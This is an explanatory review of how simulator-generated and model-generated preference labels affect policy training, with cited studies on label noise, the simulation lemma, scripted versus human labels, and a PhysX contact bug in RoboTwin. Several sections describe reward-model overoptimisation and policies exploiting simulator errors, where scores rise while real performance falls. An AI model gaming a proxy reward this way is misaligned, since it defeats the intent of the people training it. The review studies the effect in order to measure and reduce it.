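A large experiment with language models supports the first half of this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model to label 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on them. In one version they drew the labels at random, with the better answer more likely to win, and 33.6% of the labels were reversed. The smaller models still selected better answers as the number of pairs grew, and the improvement followed roughly the same curve, with a slightly looser fit.

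Random noise may do more harm over several rounds of training. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on a small language model and flipped 10% of the labels in each. The model improved until the second round and got worse in the third. They attribute the decline to mistakes that carry over when the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. The policy may also have been learning the peculiarities of the model that scored the training answers, since a different model judged the results.

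Even a huge number of consistent labels may be uninformative. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) built two million preference pairs from recordings of a simulated survival game, with no human labelling. The preferred answer in each pair was the plan recorded at a given moment in the game, and the rejected one was a plan from another moment or an altered version. A model trained with DPO learned to tell them apart almost perfectly, but it became only slightly better at guiding a player in the game. The researchers suspect that many of the rejected plans were too easy to recognise. Because this failure occurred inside the simulator, it isn't evidence about transfer, but it shows that accuracy on the pairs can be a poor measure of the policy.

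### Why the best-looking policy is overrated

A simulator's errors could also vary, so that it overrates some policies and underrates others with no overall tendency. Such errors cancel for any single policy chosen in advance, but not for the policy that scores highest.

Let S(θ) be the simulated performance of a policy θ and R(θ) its real performance. Imagine all the slightly different simulators that the researchers might have built, and suppose that for each fixed policy, S(θ) averages out to R(θ) across them. In every one of these simulators, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy:

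max S ≥ S(θ)

Averaging both sides over the simulators gives

average of max S ≥ R(θ)

This holds for every θ, including the policy that is really the best, so the winning score is on average at least as high as the best policy's real performance. The winner's real performance can't be higher than that, so the winner is overrated on average unless the same policy wins in every simulator.

The effect can be large when there are many candidates. Suppose ten policies all have a real success rate of 70%, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score in the simulator will average about 78%. With a thousand such policies it will average about 86%, although the real success rate is still 70%. Training searches through far more than a thousand policies, but most of them are so similar that their errors are similar too.

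Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the simulation optimisation bias. They treat the masses, friction and delays in a robot simulator as uncertain, draw many versions of the simulator at random, and train a policy to maximise its average performance across them. The bias shrinks on average as the number of versions grows, because exploiting the quirks of any one version then raises average performance less.

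The bias can't be computed without knowing the best possible policy, so they estimate a related quantity, which is how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a candidate policy on one random batch of simulators.
2. Draw several fresh batches and train a rival policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each rival on the rival's own simulators, with the same starting states and the same sensor noise, and record the rival's lead.
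4. Resample the recorded leads many times to get an upper confidence bound on their average.
5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, start again with larger batches.

The rivals have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. This makes the estimated shortfall too large on average, which is safer than too small. If a rival does worse than the candidate in some simulator, Muratore and colleagues look for another rival that does better there, and count the rivals' lead as zero if there is none.

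The estimate needs no real robot, which is both its appeal and its main weakness. It is informative about reality only if the real robot behaves like another draw from the same distribution of simulators. If every simulator omits the same effect, such as the bounce of a can, the candidate and its rivals will share the mistake, and the estimated shortfall can be close to zero. The estimate also doesn't measure the transfer gap.

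In their hardware tests, the problem was severe even on two simple machines, one that balanced a ball on a tilting plate and one that kept a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in every trial with the pole and in all but two with the ball. These policies were trained by reinforcement learning on simulator rewards, without preference pairs, but labels from the same simulator would presumably have favoured the same behaviour.

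### Small errors over long rollouts

The simulation lemma gives a worst-case bound on how accurate a simulator must be for its scores to be trustworthy. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for systems that learn a model of their surroundings while acting in them, and it applies equally to a hand-built simulator.

The lemma concerns one policy run in both the simulator and the world. At each step the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The effective horizon is H = 1 / (1 − γ), because rewards more than a few times H steps away hardly count. H is also the highest discounted total a policy can earn.

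Suppose the simulator's reward is off by at most e at any step, and that at most a share m of the probability of what happens next is in the wrong place. In the version stated by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, rewritten with these symbols, the two totals then differ by at most

e × H + γ × m × H²

A reward error affects the total reward only at the step where it occurs, so the effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, H. An error in predicting the next state can put the robot in a different state, and everything that follows may then differ too. Such an error can occur at about H steps and affect about H steps, so the effect grows with the square of the horizon. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses a version of this result for fixed-length tasks, and errors build up in the same way.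 The simulated and real states start out the same and drift apart by at most one step's error at each step, and the resulting differences in reward add up.

The square also makes the bound looser than it needs to be. It allows the simulator to misplace another share m of the probability at every step, and after enough steps this adds up to more than 100%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much the simulated and real futures still overlap. At least a share 1 − m of the overlap survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero but never passes it. Their bound is the smallest possible. For a simulator with correct rewards that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the two bounds come to the following shares of the highest possible total:

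| Effective horizon | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9% | 8% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

The improved bound is still discouraging for long tasks, and it is tight, so a better proof can't improve it further. Suppose a robot earns a point for each step it holds a tray. In the simulator it never drops the tray, but in reality it has a 1% chance at each step of dropping it for good. The simulator is 99% right about each step, yet after 100 steps the real robot is still holding the tray in only 37% of attempts. Over an effective horizon of 100, it earns half of what the simulator predicts, exactly as the bound allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training simulators differently rather than from sharper analysis.

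The lemma guarantees very little for preference pairs, because the two candidates' scores could each be wrong by the full bound, in opposite directions. With a horizon of 100 and an error of 1%, a label is certain to be right only if one candidate leads by more than 99 points out of 100. In practice, two rollouts that start from the same state in the same simulator often share much of their error, and the shared part cancels when their scores are compared. Real controllers also correct small deviations as they go. The lemma is more useful for identifying which labels to doubt, namely those from long rollouts that one candidate won narrowly.

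The lemma also limits how much a person can lose by deploying the policy that is best in the simulator. The loss in real performance, compared with the policy that is really best, has three parts:

- how much the simulator underrates the really best policy
- the best policy's simulated score minus the chosen policy's simulated score, which is never positive because the chosen policy scores highest
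- how much the simulator overrates the chosen policy

So the loss is at most twice the bound. In the example with the can, the simulator scores careful placement correctly (0 points), scores the drop 5 points higher than placement (−5), and overrates the drop by 55 points. The sum is 50 points, which is what the robot loses by dropping the can (40%) instead of placing it (90%). The loss comes from overrating the drop, so testing the simulator only on careful placements would have found no error.

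### What studies of reward models found

The best measurements of this rise and fall come from language models rather than robots. They track reward-model overoptimisation, in which a policy trained on a reward model's scores keeps scoring higher while its answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure true quality at many points during optimisation. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans.

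This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

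The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The gold score followed d × (g − h × d) for best-of-n sampling and d × (g − h × log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and g and h are fitted constants. The first term is the gain from optimising, and the second is the harm, which is small near the original policy but eventually outweighs the gain. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = g / (2h), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

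Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the proxies did hardly better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence made the policy stop earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The value of β in the can example works similarly, since it determines where on the curve the policy ends up but does not change the curve.

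Gao and colleagues also explain why random error alone shouldn't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain. That fraction is the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real, and more optimisation still raises the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the error must grow as optimisation raises the proxy score. This can happen when a reward model is trained on data in which longer answers won, and it continues to reward length after extra length has stopped being useful.

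DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with another language model's verdicts in place of the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises later theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which an imperfect proxy can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by recovery. In the can example, real performance would only go up if the simulator underrated the drop instead, and would fall from the start if the reference policy never fumbled.

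Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the number of labels, but Aouad and colleagues have recently derived one from a simplified model of choosing among answers of random quality. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. The limit should therefore rise with log M. A tighter limit wastes information, and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

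Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule fitted the best gold scores closely. The rule implies steeply diminishing returns, because the square root of log M grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase. The exact shape is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and was slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The researchers reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a policy, so the rule remains untested for DPO training.

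A more serious obstacle to using the rule with simulator labels is that, in both studies, the gold model that labels the pairs also defines what counts as good. Its labels can therefore be noisy but never systematically wrong. Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation that their experiments leave out a separate source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. When a simulator replaces the gold model, the mismatch is between the simulator and the world.

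Gao and colleagues expect fresh labels in every round to reduce overoptimisation. Fresh simulator labels would keep a reward model consistent with the simulator, but they wouldn't make the simulator more accurate. Following the advice to loosen the limit on KL divergence as labels accumulate could even make the policy worse. In the can example, unlimited pairs would justify an unlimited KL divergence, and the resulting robot would always drop the can and succeed 40% of the time. The safe amount of optimisation depends on how wrong the simulator is, which researchers can't learn by collecting more of its labels.

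## How closely simulated labels match human ones

One way to evaluate a simulator's labels is to have people label the same task and compare the resulting policies. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained one policy on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic oracle. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as effective to equally effective depending on the task.

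The comparison favoured the oracle because the oracle chose between clips using the task's built-in reward, and every policy was graded on that same reward. People who judged clips by other criteria would have looked like poor labellers. The human results also come from single runs, whereas the synthetic ones are averages of five.

Human labels did much better than simulated ones on one task, in which a four-legged robot called Ant learns to walk. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot was "standing upright". The built-in reward already included a bonus for this, but the bonus was less useful than the human choices. It seems to have put too little weight on standing upright as a step towards walking, since a robot lying on its back can't walk. The advantage may not come entirely from human judgment, because the researchers put the hint in the instructions and could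 presumably have rewritten the bonus instead.

Results were similar in seven Atari games. With 5,500 human labels per game, policies usually did as well as with the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two are hard to follow. Human labels had the advantage in the racing game Enduro, where a policy that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car and so learns little from the game's points. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels played better than one trained on the points.

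Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour to label. They had no synthetic oracle to compare with because the task had no built-in reward, and someone would have had to write one first.

### Programs that imitate human mistakes

An oracle that never errs makes training methods look better than they would with people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark in which a program labels clips by the task's reward and then gets some of them wrong in ways that people might. If r_t is the reward at step t of a clip with T steps, the program first computes a weighted total for each clip:

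S = sum over all steps of γ^(T − t) × r_t

It then applies the Bradley-Terry model to the two totals, each multiplied by a constant k:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(k × (S₁ − S₂))

Here σ is again the logistic function, and k sets how reliably the higher total wins, from a coin toss at k = 0 to certainty as k grows without limit. The discount γ makes early steps count for less when it is below 1. Changing one setting at a time gives five imperfect "teachers":

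- The random teacher has k = 1, so it often gets close comparisons wrong and rarely gets clear ones wrong.
- The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9. A step ten places before the end of the clip counts 35% as much as the last step, and a step fifty places before the end counts 0.5% as much.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its labels, however obvious the right answer is.
- The skipping teacher discards a pair if neither clip's total reaches a threshold.
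- The "equal" teacher declares a tie if the two totals are closer than a threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, which gives perfect labels, and from the teachers that skip pairs or mark them as ties, but they often did poorly with the mistaken and random teachers. On a difficult walking task, skipped pairs and ties gave better results than the oracle's labels. Wrong labels therefore seem much worse than missing ones, which supports the common practice of dropping pairs that are too close to call.

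A more basic limitation is that these teachers all start from the task's reward and add errors to it, so none can represent a person who prefers something the reward leaves out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any single teacher may fail to match real people, and suggest combining several kinds of error. That would make the labels messier, but they would still be based on the same reward. Researchers still use the scheme, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts it to label single clips as good or bad.

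*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a human error that isn't on the list. People judge an unfinished attempt partly by what they expect the robot to do next. Someone who misjudges the robot's abilities may prefer a risky first move when the safe one is better, or the reverse, and may make the same mistake every time. In that case, collecting more labels from that person would not average out the error.

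### Scripted and human labels on the same tasks

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared human labels with those of a scripted teacher, which works like the 2017 oracle. The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per task themselves. They fitted three reward models to each set of labels. One scores each moment separately, one is a recurrent network that takes earlier moments into account, and the third, the Preference Transformer, can also give some moments more weight than others. They then used these rewards to train policies on recorded robot data.

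The table shows average results in simulation. For the maze, hopping and walking tasks, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of an expert. For the robot arm, the figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Separate moments | 26 | 20 |
| | Recurrent | 39 | 24 |
| | Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 |
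| Hopping and walking | Separate moments | 80 | 62 |
| | Recurrent | 86 | 71 |
| | Preference Transformer | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Separate moments | 77 | 73 |
| | Recurrent | 73 | 69 |
| | Preference Transformer | 78 | 75 |

The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on every group of tasks, while the Preference Transformer did about equally well with both. On the hopping and walking tasks, the recurrent model came first with scripted labels but finished 13 points behind the Preference Transformer with human labels. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, a researcher who had used scripted labels to choose a method for human labels could easily have picked the wrong one.

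Kim and colleagues found that human labels often differed from the script's. In one pair of clips, the ant closer to the goal has flipped over. The script ranks that clip higher because it only adds up what happened during the three seconds, and that ant is closer. People also predict what comes next, and they prefer the other clip. Their choice is arguably better even by the reward's own standard, because an overturned ant will not reach the goal after the clip ends. In another pair, the script does not account for a walking robot falling.

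Human labels are sometimes easier to learn from than scripted ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) combined the Preference Transformer with a different learning algorithm, and the combination did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison, in *Uni-RLHF*, hiring about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics. On simulated running, hopping and walking, the better source of labels depended on the learning algorithm and the reward model. With one algorithm, a simple reward model averaged 74 with scripted labels and 73 with crowd labels. With another, the same reward model averaged 75 with scripted labels and only 52 with crowd labels, but a transformer reward model did better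 with crowd labels, averaging 72 compared with 63 for scripted ones.

In a study of five Atari games, policies trained on crowd labels did at least as well as those trained on scripted labels. Scores were nearly equal in three of the games. In Breakout, the average score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted labels. In Qbert, where human labels had failed in 2017, the averages were about 11,300 and 8,200. The policies in this study learned from recordings of fairly good play, which may be why human labels worked in Qbert this time.

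The driving results are more informative, because Yuan and colleagues also trained policies directly on the reward that the script used. These are the shares of simulated drives that succeeded:

| Scenario | Reward used directly | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Other cars cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
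| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

For cruising, the reward worked well when the policy learned from it directly, so the scripted labels must have lost information by reducing it to winners and losers. For the left turn, the reward did equally badly whether the policy learned from it directly or through the scripted labels, which suggests that the reward was the problem. In one example, the car trained on it failed to slow down and hit a vehicle waiting ahead, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. The reward subtracts 40 points for a collision and 0.3 points for every tenth of a second, so waiting about 13 seconds loses as many points as a collision, not counting the 20 points for reaching the goal. The researchers had adjusted the reward several times before choosing this version.

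Yuan and colleagues gave the crowdworkers five worked examples per task and discarded labels from work that scored too low on a set of expert-labelled pairs. In a trial on the left turn, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The results therefore apply to people who had learned the researchers' standard. All the driving was simulated, so the study can't show which policy would do better on a real road.

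Human and program labels agree more often when there is a correct answer to check against. In *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), a program compares two attempts to mark the objects in an image by measuring their overlap with a known correct version. Twenty people made 600 such comparisons and agreed with the program 97% of the time when the difference in overlap was large, 95% when it was moderate and 84% when it was small. Mistakes about near ties do little harm, since either answer is almost as good. The disagreement over the overturned ant is worse because the program can be confidently wrong in that case.

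### Language models as annotators

Chat assistants usually have no built-in reward that a script can add up, so their automatic labels come from language models. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early check of such labels in *AlpacaFarm*. They built 13 simulated annotators from different language models and instructions, and compared their choices with the majority vote of three people. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person, whose labels cost 25 times as much.

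*AlpacaFarm* was meant for comparing training methods cheaply, so that researchers could then retrain the best one on human labels. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were too consistent for this purpose. Policies trained on human labels improved at first and then got worse as they overoptimised the reward model, but policies trained on GPT-4's labels did not show this decline. GPT-4's labels also made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning, the opposite of the result with human labels. The decline returned when Dubois and colleagues used the mixed annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels at random during training, which would lower 65% agreement with humans to about 58%.

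The simulated ranking of methods closely matched the human one. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means the same order, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers trained themselves. This is better than the result for the scripted robot labels, but it covers only a few methods, one small starting model and fairly simple requests.

A simulator that ranks methods correctly may still be a poor source of training labels. Dubois and colleagues had people compare several trained assistants with an older OpenAI model. The starting assistant won 44% of these comparisons. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 55% with human labels and to 50% with GPT-4's labels. Training on the noisy labels, which imitated human variability best, produced a win rate of 43%.

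The GPT-4 result is surprising at first, because its labels agreed with the majority about as often as one person's did and were far more consistent. The explanation may be that people depart from the majority in different ways, which partly cancel out over thousands of labels, whereas one model repeats the same departures. An agreement rate counts both kinds of error equally, even though the repeated ones would affect training more. The human-trained assistant may also have had an advantage because crowdworkers supplied both its labels and the final verdicts, so it could learn their tastes, such as a preference for longer answers. But it should learn those tastes if the aim is to satisfy those people.

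Agreement between several models isn't a reliable check either. *AERO* (2026) uses an ensemble of reward models to label pairs on which its members largely agree, and sends other pairs to a more trusted oracle. In an audit of 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled, the oracle agreed with only 76% of the labels. *AERO* trains the ensemble only on the oracle's labels, so these errors don't feed back into it.

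### When the same simulator trains and tests

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did. The reward model is based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. For every pair of answers, it scores each one, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the two scores into the probability of choosing each answer, and draws a choice at random with those probabilities. The policy is a much smaller model, with nine billion parameters.

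Asghari and colleagues study how to learn from fewer labels. Their method attaches 100 small networks to the policy's own reward model, and these networks give different estimates of each answer's quality. For each request, the method generates 16 answers and asks for a label on the pair about which the networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, it matched a standard method that had used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the standard one, but they did not run an experiment of that size.

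The study measured success with the same simulator that had supplied the labels. The simulator compared the trained policy's answers with the original policy's on 1,000 new requests, and the win rate was its average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer. The study reports no test in which people judged the trained policy.

Scoring a policy with the same simulator that labelled its training data is a reasonable way to measure how quickly a method learns one fixed set of preferences, but it can't show how much of the improvement people would notice. Suppose training makes answers more accurate, which adds 5 points to the win rate with both people and the simulator. Suppose it also makes them wordier, which adds another 5 points with the simulator but subtracts 5 with people. The win rate would then rise by 10 points with the simulator and stay the same with people. Testing on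 new requests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the simulator would favour wordy answers there too. A method that learns faster might also pick up this bias faster.

The set-up probably also makes learning easier because the simulator generates choices with exactly the Bradley-Terry formula that the policy's reward model assumes. Real people may not follow that formula, and they may disagree with each other in ways that more labels won't resolve. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over because the simulator is much larger than the policy and makes more complex choices than the policy can easily imitate. This is a good reason to expect the faster method to remain faster with people, but not to expect the same tenfold saving.

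A second evaluator can reveal some of these problems, but not a bias that both evaluators share. *AERO*, for example, compares the gains measured by one reward model with those on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test that corrects for the length of answers.

### Eleven machine comparisons against three human ones

The strongest result in favour of automatic labels comes from *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on driving. A motion model proposes 12 paths for the car over the next five seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, receives recent camera pictures, the car's speed and route, and an overhead view of each path. It describes the scene and its risks step by step, then picks one path. Pairing the chosen path with each of the other 11 gives 11 preference pairs for DPO. These labels are a model's judgments of drawn paths rather than simulator labels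 in the strict sense, because no physics engine computes what would happen.

Each scene in the test data has three paths that people rated from 0 to 10. A policy's path is scored by comparing it with these rated paths, so nobody rated the policy's own output. The table also gives the average distance between the policy's path and the one people rated highest.

| Training | Human-rated score | Distance from best-rated path |
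|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Machine pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the best-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then machine pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on machine pairs gave a higher score than training on human pairs, even though the human pairs came from the same kind of rated paths that the test uses. The lead was only 0.15 points on 479 scenes, and Xu and colleagues report no margin of error. Human pairs did better on distance. The higher-scoring policy also relied on human ratings, because it had first learned to imitate the path people liked best. Without that step, machine pairs gave a lower score than imitation alone and made the distance worse than it had been before training.

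Xu and colleagues attribute the higher score to the number of comparisons. People supplied only three pairs per scene, which can be noisy, while the language model supplied up to 11, giving more examples of what to avoid. This may be right, but the pairs also differed in where their paths came from. The machine pairs contain paths that the policy had proposed, so they correct mistakes it was likely to make, whereas the human pairs contain paths from the dataset, which the policy might never have chosen.

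The 11 machine-labeled pairs also carry less information than their number suggests. They all come from choosing one path out of 12, and they don't rank the other 11 paths against each other. That choice conveys at most 3.6 bits. The three human pairs amount to a full ranking of three paths, which conveys up to 2.6 bits. The machine labels still have an advantage, but it is much smaller than 11 to 3.

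The language model was not clearly better at judging paths, either. The paths it chose averaged 7.30 when scored directly, compared with 7.23 for the paths to which the motion model gave the highest probability. Xu and colleagues point out that the score is insensitive to small improvements once a path is close enough to a rated one, and the chosen paths were 8% closer to the best-rated path. Even so, such a small advantage seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

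Three experiments could separate the explanations. People could choose among the same 12 paths, which would change only the source of the labels. The language model could rank the three human-rated paths, which would test its judgment on the same number of pairs. Training on a path picked at random from the 12 would show how much of the gain depends on judgment. Xu and colleagues report none of these experiments, so their result shows that machine-labeled pairs can usefully add to human data, but not that the language model judges driving better than people.

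## When the simulated physics is wrong

The bug that throws a can out of RoboTwin's basket misleads both human and automatic judges of the rollout. Physics engines also contain deliberate approximations, because exact physics would take far too long to compute.

### Contact, friction and motors

A physics engine stores the position and velocity of every object and updates them in small time steps, which last 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin. In each step it finds the objects that touch, works out the forces on them, and moves everything accordingly. The simplest way to do this is Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during the step:

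new position = old position + step length × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + step length × force / mass

Euler's method treats the force as constant during each time step, when it actually changes, and this error can add energy to the simulation. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πfh)² at every step, where f is the number of bounces per second and h is the step length in seconds. With one bounce per second and 4-millisecond steps, the energy grows by 17% every second. Most engines now use better methods, but setting the step length still involves a trade-off between accuracy and speed.

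Contact is harder to simulate than free movement because the forces appear suddenly and can be very large. PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, treats objects as perfectly hard. If two of them overlap at the end of a time step, it pushes them apart within the next one. MuJoCo lets objects sink into each other slightly and separates them over several steps. According to MuJoCo's documentation, an object resting on a soft surface should rise a little when something pushes it sideways. This is realistic for a rubber pad but wrong for a steel part on a steel table, where the error could determine whether the part slides into a tight slot.

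Wong and colleagues cite a comparison in which one contact solver produced almost three times as much error in position and orientation during manipulation as another.

Friction lets a gripper hold an object until the force along the contact surface exceeds a limit, which is the same in every direction. Some engines replace this circular limit with a polygon, which is easier to compute. *Rigid Collision Resolution*, a page in the documentation for the Genesis physics engine, notes that this makes friction depend slightly on direction. In the crudest version, which limits forward and sideways forces separately, the grip is 41% too strong along the diagonal. A grasp that pulls diagonally could then hold in the simulator but slip in reality. If the scoring rule breaks ties by speed, it could rank that grasp above a slower one that works in reality.

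Motors don't respond instantly either. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fitted a simple motor model to recorded torques from the four-legged robot ANYmal D and got a delay of 20 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 2 centimetres in that time. A simulator without the delay might therefore favour a fast throw that releases a can exactly over the basket, but the real gripper would open too late. Wong and colleagues cite an assembly task in which a policy succeeded on the real robot half the time when its simulator modelled noise and the gradual execution of commands, and never otherwise.

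### Noise, unfair penalties and exploits

These errors can affect training in three ways. Some only add noise, favoring one candidate or the other at random. Collecting more pairs reduces the damage, as it does with randomly flipped labels.

Other errors penalise good behaviour. Suppose the simulator wrongly marks the best way to place a can as a failure but scores everything else correctly. The robot will then learn the second-best way. The loss is limited to the difference between the two, though this can be large if the alternatives are poor.

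The most dangerous simulator errors reward behaviour that fails in reality, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even if it is very rare at first. If an action scores 1 higher than the alternatives and the reference policy takes it in 0.1% of attempts, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 takes it in 96%. A researcher could easily miss the action when inspecting a few hundred rollouts of the reference policy.

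One bug can have more than one of these effects, as the thrown cans in RoboTwin show.

### Why the can leaves the basket

Zhou and colleagues traced the can with SimuGuard, a tool that records every object and contact at every physics step. It flags a contact artifact when an object starts moving after a contact at a speed that neither gravity nor the robot can account for. Five robotics engineers checked a sample of clips from the can task. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of 40 flagged clips and in none of 20 unflagged clips that had been chosen to be difficult.

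The main policy in the audit was LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions. The artifacts in its runs were concentrated in five of RoboTwin's 50 tasks, all involving baskets or bowls with thin walls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 attempts at these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one.

The cause is a single fixed threshold in the physics engine, PhysX. PhysX divides the can and the basket into small solid pieces and searches for the closest points between them. The search builds triangles and discards any that are too thin to be useful. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, tests for this by comparing a measure of the triangle's area with the threshold, whatever the size of the objects. It therefore discards every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, including useful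 ones from the small pieces of a basket wall.

The search then stops before finding the closest points, and the engine measures from the wrong side of the wall. It reports the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces were typically 15 millimetres apart, but the typical reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes the overlap within one 4-millisecond step, so an object has to move at 5.4 metres per second to cover that distance.

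PhysX 5.4.0 has a much smaller threshold. When the researchers used it to recompute 20 false contacts, all 20 disappeared, while four real contacts kept their depth. SAPIEN, the simulator RoboTwin runs on, still came with PhysX 5.3.1 in the releases they checked.

Better robot control doesn't solve the problem. RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, which uses the exact position of every object, failed the can task in 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the engine threw the can. RoboTwin skips a scene if the demonstration fails, so the bug also affects which scenes the policies are tested on. A researcher who collected preference pairs under the same rule would get none from those scenes.

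### What the artifacts would do to labels

To estimate what would have happened without the ejections, Zhou and colleagues replayed each affected attempt with the same robot commands. They limited how fast the engine could push the object away for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, then used the benchmark's script to judge the result again.

| | Recorded as failure | Recorded as success |
|---|---|---|
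| Attempts at the five tasks | 44 | 216 |
| Attempts with an artifact | 40 | 19 |
| Verdict changed in the replay | 21 | 10 |

Some recorded successes were also luck, since a thrown can may land back in the basket. Of the 260 verdicts, 31 changed, but the success rate rose only from 83.1% to 87.3% because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The same limit changed no outcomes in 133 attempts without an artifact.

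The exact number of wrong verdicts depends on the correction. When the researchers limited every object until the end of the attempt, 32 of the 40 failures passed, rather than 21. A replay also repeats the recorded commands, but a policy that still had a can in its basket might have acted differently.

Repairing the engine avoids these problems. Zhou and colleagues changed only the threshold and reran LingBot-VA on the five tasks. It succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, up from 89 in the original engine, and the artifacts disappeared. On 39 other tasks, its results hardly changed, going from 721 to 719 successes in 780 attempts.

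A cruder repair, keeping the speed limit on for whole attempts, lowered LingBot-VA's success rate at placing other objects in a basket from 90% to 50%.

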